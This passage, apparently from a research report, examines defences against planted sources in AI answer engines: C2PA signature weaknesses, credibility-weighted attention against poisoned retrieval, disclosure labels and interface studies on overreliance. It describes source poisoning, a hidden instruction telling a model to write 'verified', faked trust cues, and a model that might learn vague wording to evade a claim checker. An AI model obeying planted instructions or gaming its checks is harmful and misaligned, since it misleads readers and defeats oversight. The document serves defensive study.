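A signature shows who signed something and that the signed parts haven't changed, but a planted page could pass both checks. If Germain had signed the article about hot-dog-eating journalists, the signature would have correctly named Germain as the publisher, even though the championship in the article was invented. The IPTC says it makes no claims about the truth of a verified publisher's content, and C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". Signatures are more useful against impersonation, such as a planted paper that falsely names a university as its publisher.

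The signer may also have lost control of the key. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still showed the signature as valid, another showed it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA's rules make checking for revocation optional, partly to protect privacy.

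Golaszewski and colleagues also managed to replace the timestamp on a signed image and change the location recorded by a Google Pixel phone without the checking tools detecting either change. C2PA says tools can validate signatures with trusted timestamps indefinitely, but an image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Version 2.3 adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. These are mostly faults in how the system uses signatures, so C2PA could fix them, but a signed statement could still be false.

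A provenance badge is also a trust cue. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 6,114 people in which provenance labels made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. Attackers therefore have a reason to copy the labels. Anyone can put a picture of a badge on a page, and an attacker could hide an instruction for a model to write "verified" next to a link. Readers can rely on a badge only if software outside the attacker's control checks the signature and displays the result.

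### Giving rated sources more influence

Credibility weighting gives retrieved documents with higher credibility scores more influence over the answer. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) did this by training a model to use a credibility label on each document. In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) did it without retraining.

CrAM changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word in the input affects the next word of the answer. Attention works through many parallel units called heads. CrAM first rescales the scores:

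$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The lowest-rated document gets 0 and the highest gets 1. CrAM multiplies the attention on each document's words by its rescaled score, then adjusts the results so they add up to one. It does this only in the attention heads that contribute most to repeating false claims. To find these heads, Deng and colleagues used 100 sample questions from each dataset, blocked a false document in one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell.

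The table shows how often three models gave exactly the right answer to trivia questions. The last three columns show the results when the model read four Wikipedia documents and one false document.

| Model | No documents | Four good documents | False document added | Scores stated in the prompt | CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 28.0% | 55.3% | 25.0% | 27.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.4% | 62.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% | 59.9% |
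| Llama 3 8B | 55.7% | 64.3% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 64.4% |

One false document among five made every model less accurate than it was with no documents, and CrAM restored almost all of the lost accuracy. But the models are small and old, and the table shows what CrAM can do with perfect ratings, because every good document had a score of 10 and every false one a score of 1. CrAM also beat simpler methods, including one that discarded low-rated documents, when GPT-3.5 assigned the scores.

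The false documents may also have made the task easier. On a second set of questions, all three models did better with CrAM and a false document than with four good documents alone. Deng and colleagues think this is because some false documents mentioned the right answer while denying it.

Later work still depends on the quality of the ratings. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses a harder test, in which three false documents support the same wrong answer. It treats results with perfect ratings as an upper bound and also tests ratings that a model assigns.

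### Whose ratings, and what they miss

Critics worry that ratings will favour established publishers, and CrAM's formula shows how that could happen. If three documents score 8, 9 and 10, the formula converts the scores to 0, 0.5 and 1, so a local newspaper rated 8 out of 10 would get no attention in the heads that CrAM changes. Using signatures as a rating signal could add to the problem. Kaye and Dixon, in *privacy identity and trust in c2pa*, point out that the absence of C2PA data can itself lower trust, and small publishers may not have the means to sign. Some people also have good reasons not to sign. Masnick, of the blog Techdirt, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to pass on footage anonymously, but her C2PA-enabled software has asked for her name and email address.

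A credibility rating needn't depend on fame. Deng and colleagues define credibility as the probability that a document contains no misinformation, so an accurate page by an unknown author should score well. Simply dividing each score by 10 would also penalize the local newspaper less, though it would suppress false documents less too. Estimating the probability is harder. A model that rates pages may respond to the same cues that attackers fake, as the research agents tested by Zhu and colleagues did when a planted document named a respected institution. Signatures could help show that the institution didn't publish the document.

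Someone also has to choose the ratings. *TrustRAG* (2026) gives this job to committees and records their scores on blockchains, shared records that are hard to alter. Each answer comes with a certificate that lets anyone check which scores the system used. The committee could still be wrong or biased, and the certificate would then confirm only that the system had correctly applied a bad score. Supporters can fairly reply that search engine rankings already favour some publishers, and that the others could at least challenge published ratings.

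Ratings are least useful when an answer credits a false claim to a trusted source. If the attacker's page has a low rating, weighting may keep the claim out of the answer. But once the claim is in the answer, a high rating for the cited page only makes the answer look more trustworthy, and the system needs the support and causal checks to catch the error. A comment on a popular page poses a similar problem because it may inherit the whole site's rating. Relative ratings also can't help much if the attacker wrote every page the system found.

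### Platform rules and laws

Few existing rules deal directly with planted sources. Google's spam policies come closest. Since March 2024, they have banned producing pages in bulk to manipulate search rankings, whether people or AI write them. If Google removes a planted page from its index, the page should also stay out of AI Overviews. But a ban on bulk production does little to stop a single article like Germain's.

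In China, the law on GEO abuse is unsettled. According to Zhao Binghao, a professor cited by Caixin Global, advertising and competition laws were designed for traditional media and don't clearly define the abuse, liability or penalties. Courts or regulators could still apply these laws to planted sources. Zhao wants faster legislation, higher penalties and shared responsibility. Meanwhile, Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot filters content in several layers, and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature.

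The EU's transparency duties are mainly about labelling AI content. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers, from 2 August 2026, to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Masnick reports that these rules led Anthropic to watermark its models' text. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties don't cover a planted page written by hand, and a label on an AI-written page doesn't show whether its claims are false.

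Advertising law covers some planted sources, based on who paid for them rather than whether they are true. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission requires clear labels on paid advertisements. But a label may not help someone who reads only the AI answer, because the model can repeat the ad's praise without the label.

### The case for disclosure in the answer

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, want to close that gap with labels in the answer. They argue that GEO puts promotion into the reviews and forum posts that a model uses as evidence, so the reader sees nothing that looks like an advertisement. Companies that hide their motives then do better than those that advertise openly, which encourages others to hide theirs. Better defences against false content wouldn't solve this, because promotional content can be accurate. Caixin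 Global reports that Chinese vendors charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter to shape the AI answers investors get about a company's earnings, and promise that 80% to 90% of those who ask will see the tailored version.

Under the proposal, an answer engine would show a label when a source that the model read, or cited for a key claim, has a clear commercial marker. Examples are a link that earns the publisher a commission, the tag `rel="sponsored"` in a page's code, and structured data about funding. To comply, a provider would have to:

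- check every retrieved page for these markers and record which pages the model read
- measure how often its labels are wrong or missing, and update its methods as tactics change
- test the wording and placement of the labels on users, and explain that a commercial link doesn't make a claim incorrect.

Wen and colleagues also want policymakers to extend FTC-style rules to answer engines, and want regulators to require a general description of how the engines select sources.

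Critics object that unreliable labels would reduce trust in accurate answers. Wen and colleagues reply that providers should rely only on clear markers, so that few labels are wrong. But honest publishers add these markers themselves, and covert promoters leave them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paid content influences 300 of 1,000 answers but only 60 of those use pages with markers. If a provider labels those 60 and wrongly labels 3 others, about 95% of its labels are correct. But 240 of the 937 unlabelled answers (26%) are also influenced, compared with 30% of all answers, so readers learn little from the absence of a label. The labels could also penalise publishers for being open about their funding.

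The proposal therefore depends heavily on its other part, that platforms should demote or exclude sources that hide commercial influence. Platforms would first have to find these sources, as Tang and colleagues did by tracing coordinated accounts. Wen and colleagues suggest that outside auditors put the same questions to several engines every day for two weeks and then weekly, at an estimated cost of $50 to $300. An audit would need to vary the wording of its questions, because when Wen and colleagues rephrased 30 questions, the Gemini models they tested cited a different set of websites every time.

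## Interfaces that help readers check an answer

A source label, or any other display meant to help people check an AI answer, is useful only if it changes which answers they accept. In recent experiments, several displays changed how much people trusted an answer without improving their decisions. Short passages from the source worked better than AI-written explanations, which led people to accept many more wrong answers. None of these experiments tested a display against someone trying to abuse it.

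### Four outcomes

A reader can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be right or wrong.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader accepts it | Good outcome | Overreliance |
| Reader rejects it | Underreliance | Good outcome |

A good display helps people accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones, without making them much worse at the other. If people accept more right and wrong answers alike, the display has only made them rely on the system more. Showing sources met this standard in the Theta experiment, where it reduced acceptance of wrong answers but not of right ones.

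### Confidence labels and shaded words

*When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026, showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Among people who saw a confidence indicator, ratings averaged 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers had assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right, so a meaningless indicator changed ratings as much as correctness did, and its effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. The type of indicator stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right.

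In eight interviews, people also disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

That experiment recorded only opinions. In May 2026, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* also recorded the decisions of 192 people who answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that got half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model was less sure of.

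| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Shading raised agreement with the AI by about six points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Li and Aral's highlighting lowered trust, perhaps because its orange marked claims that conflicted with evidence, not just words the model was unsure of. No display significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The diagram mainly made people check elsewhere less often. With the diagram, they clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

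Better uncertainty estimates might have produced better results. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good estimates, and a display can't help readers much when the estimates are poorly calibrated. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail, because the shading used the model's internal probabilities and the other two used scores that the model generated as text.

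*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports similarly disappointing results from a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

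### Source passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check AI answers about articles on threatened animals. The questions included where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false ones that the researchers had asked a model to write. The 162 participants saw either the full article, three paragraphs picked by a search program, or an explanation written by an AI.

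| Help shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | Seconds per answer | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 45.8 | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33.0 | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25.4 | 5.4 |

(The first two columns are calculated from the overall rates of acceptance and correct judgement.)

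The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people made very different mistakes. With 100 answers to check, someone reading the paragraphs would accept about 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones. Someone reading the explanations would accept 18 wrong answers and reject only 1 right one. The explanations would save about eight seconds per answer, which isn't worth it if accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences.

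The instructions help explain why the explanations were so persuasive. The researchers told the model to justify the answer it was given, whether right or wrong. But they told participants that a different AI would "check the answer and explain why it thinks the answer is correct or not". People were reading one side of an argument and thought it was a review. (The model did sometimes say that a wrong answer was wrong.)

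A passage gives readers something to compare with the answer. The search program looked for paragraphs that matched the AI's answer, so if the answer was false, the closest paragraphs often wouldn't contain it. But three paragraphs can also leave out the evidence for a right answer. Irons and colleagues tentatively suggest that people tended to reject the answer when this happened, which would explain why those who saw paragraphs rejected the most right answers.

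Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation. Software that gathers information tends to help people, while software that recommends a decision can make them worse at noticing its errors. The difference in acceptance was greatest for answers that were lists or summaries, which are harder to check than a single place name. The analysis left out articles where participants opened little or none of the help, so the results describe people who use it.

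Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is beside them. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, with two source documents one click away in the same window. They used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without a written explanation, and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type. These differences could easily be due to chance. But explanations did reduce reading. People opened both documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. People open sources far less often in ordinary browsing.

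### Matching claims to evidence

*PaperTrail*, from February 2026, splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. In a study, 26 NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary citations for the other.

Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations. Reliance, measured by how much of the draft remained after editing (1 means no changes), was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, so lower trust didn't lead to more editing. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes, and the software was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

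Even so, the amount of editing is a poor measure of the four outcomes. Someone who corrected only the number that mattered would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing, and deleting a true sentence counts as much as deleting a false one.

The chatbot in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (November 2026) cites the steps of its data analysis. A reader can point to a percentage and see, for example, that the system selected mobile visitors from South Africa and counted how many put something in their cart. In one experiment, 90 people rated ten claims, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

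| Shown with the claim | Rating of correct claims | Rating of incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked analysis steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

This interface helped readers tell right from wrong more clearly than any other display discussed here, but under favourable conditions. It coloured each wrong claim red, along with the step or figure that conflicted with it. Because the researchers had planted the errors themselves, the red was always correct. Automated checkers are less reliable, so the result mostly shows that people believe accurate warnings.

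In an earlier experiment with 90 other people, every claim was correct and nothing was red. Linked steps and code raised ratings by similar amounts, from 0.93 for claims shown alone to 2.55 and 2.44. More than half of the people who saw code had little or no programming experience, so merely seeing technical-looking support may have reassured some of them. The researchers caution that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether people made better decisions. They didn't report how long each display took to use.

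### When the display becomes the target

A warning or a supporting passage is also a trust cue, so an attacker can try to fake it or supply false evidence for it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the damage this could do. In the study, 46 physicians were each asked 16 dermatology questions. They answered alone, then saw an answer and sources from an AI assistant called CORA, judged whether the sources supported its answer, and could change their own.

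CORA helped physicians overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Apparent support from CORA's sources was also an informative cue, since it was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians who rated its sources found at least one supportive, and on 66% of the others.

When the physician had started out right and CORA was wrong, physicians who saw no supporting source kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

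These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answers, so some may have found a source supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them. No attacker caused CORA's errors, but a successful source-poisoning attack would also leave readers with a wrong answer to check.

Most of the other displays have a similar weakness. A planted page could supply the passage that readers see, lead PaperTrail to mark a false claim as supported, or raise a confidence score. The diagram of reasoning steps could also discourage readers from searching elsewhere, where they might find evidence against a planted page.

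Training could make a display less useful even without an attacker. If developers rewarded a model for producing few unsupported claims, it might learn to write vaguer sentences that a checker is less likely to flag.

*VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. The paper's tool for checking AI answers in food science interrupts users before they accept an answer and lets them inspect and repair the evidence.

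Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested deliberate manipulation in *When AI Persuades*. They gave more than 200 people AI recommendations with explanations, some of which they had framed to make a wrong recommendation credible. People trusted these almost as much as honest explanations of right recommendations. The most effective ones resembled expert communication, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence such as citations or statistics. The comparison doesn't show how much the framing added to people's trust, since they might have trusted an ordinary explanation of a wrong recommendation nearly as much. The experiment also didn't test displays meant to expose misleading explanations.

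A proper test of a display would need to include correct answers, ordinary mistakes and attacks. Suppose the AI gives the wrong dose for a supplement. One group would see only the answer, a second would also see a passage from a genuine page that contradicts it, and a third would see the answer with a passage from a planted page that agrees with it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the display helps readers catch ordinary mistakes, and the third group's results would show whether an attacker can use the display to mislead readers.

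The attacker should know how the display works and be able to adapt to it. The test should also include attempts to make true answers look doubtful, which could lead people to rely on them too little. Wrong answers should be about as common as in everyday use. Several of these experiments had errors in 30% to 50% of answers, which may make people unusually alert. Researchers would need to record what people decided, how long they took and whether they looked beyond the display.
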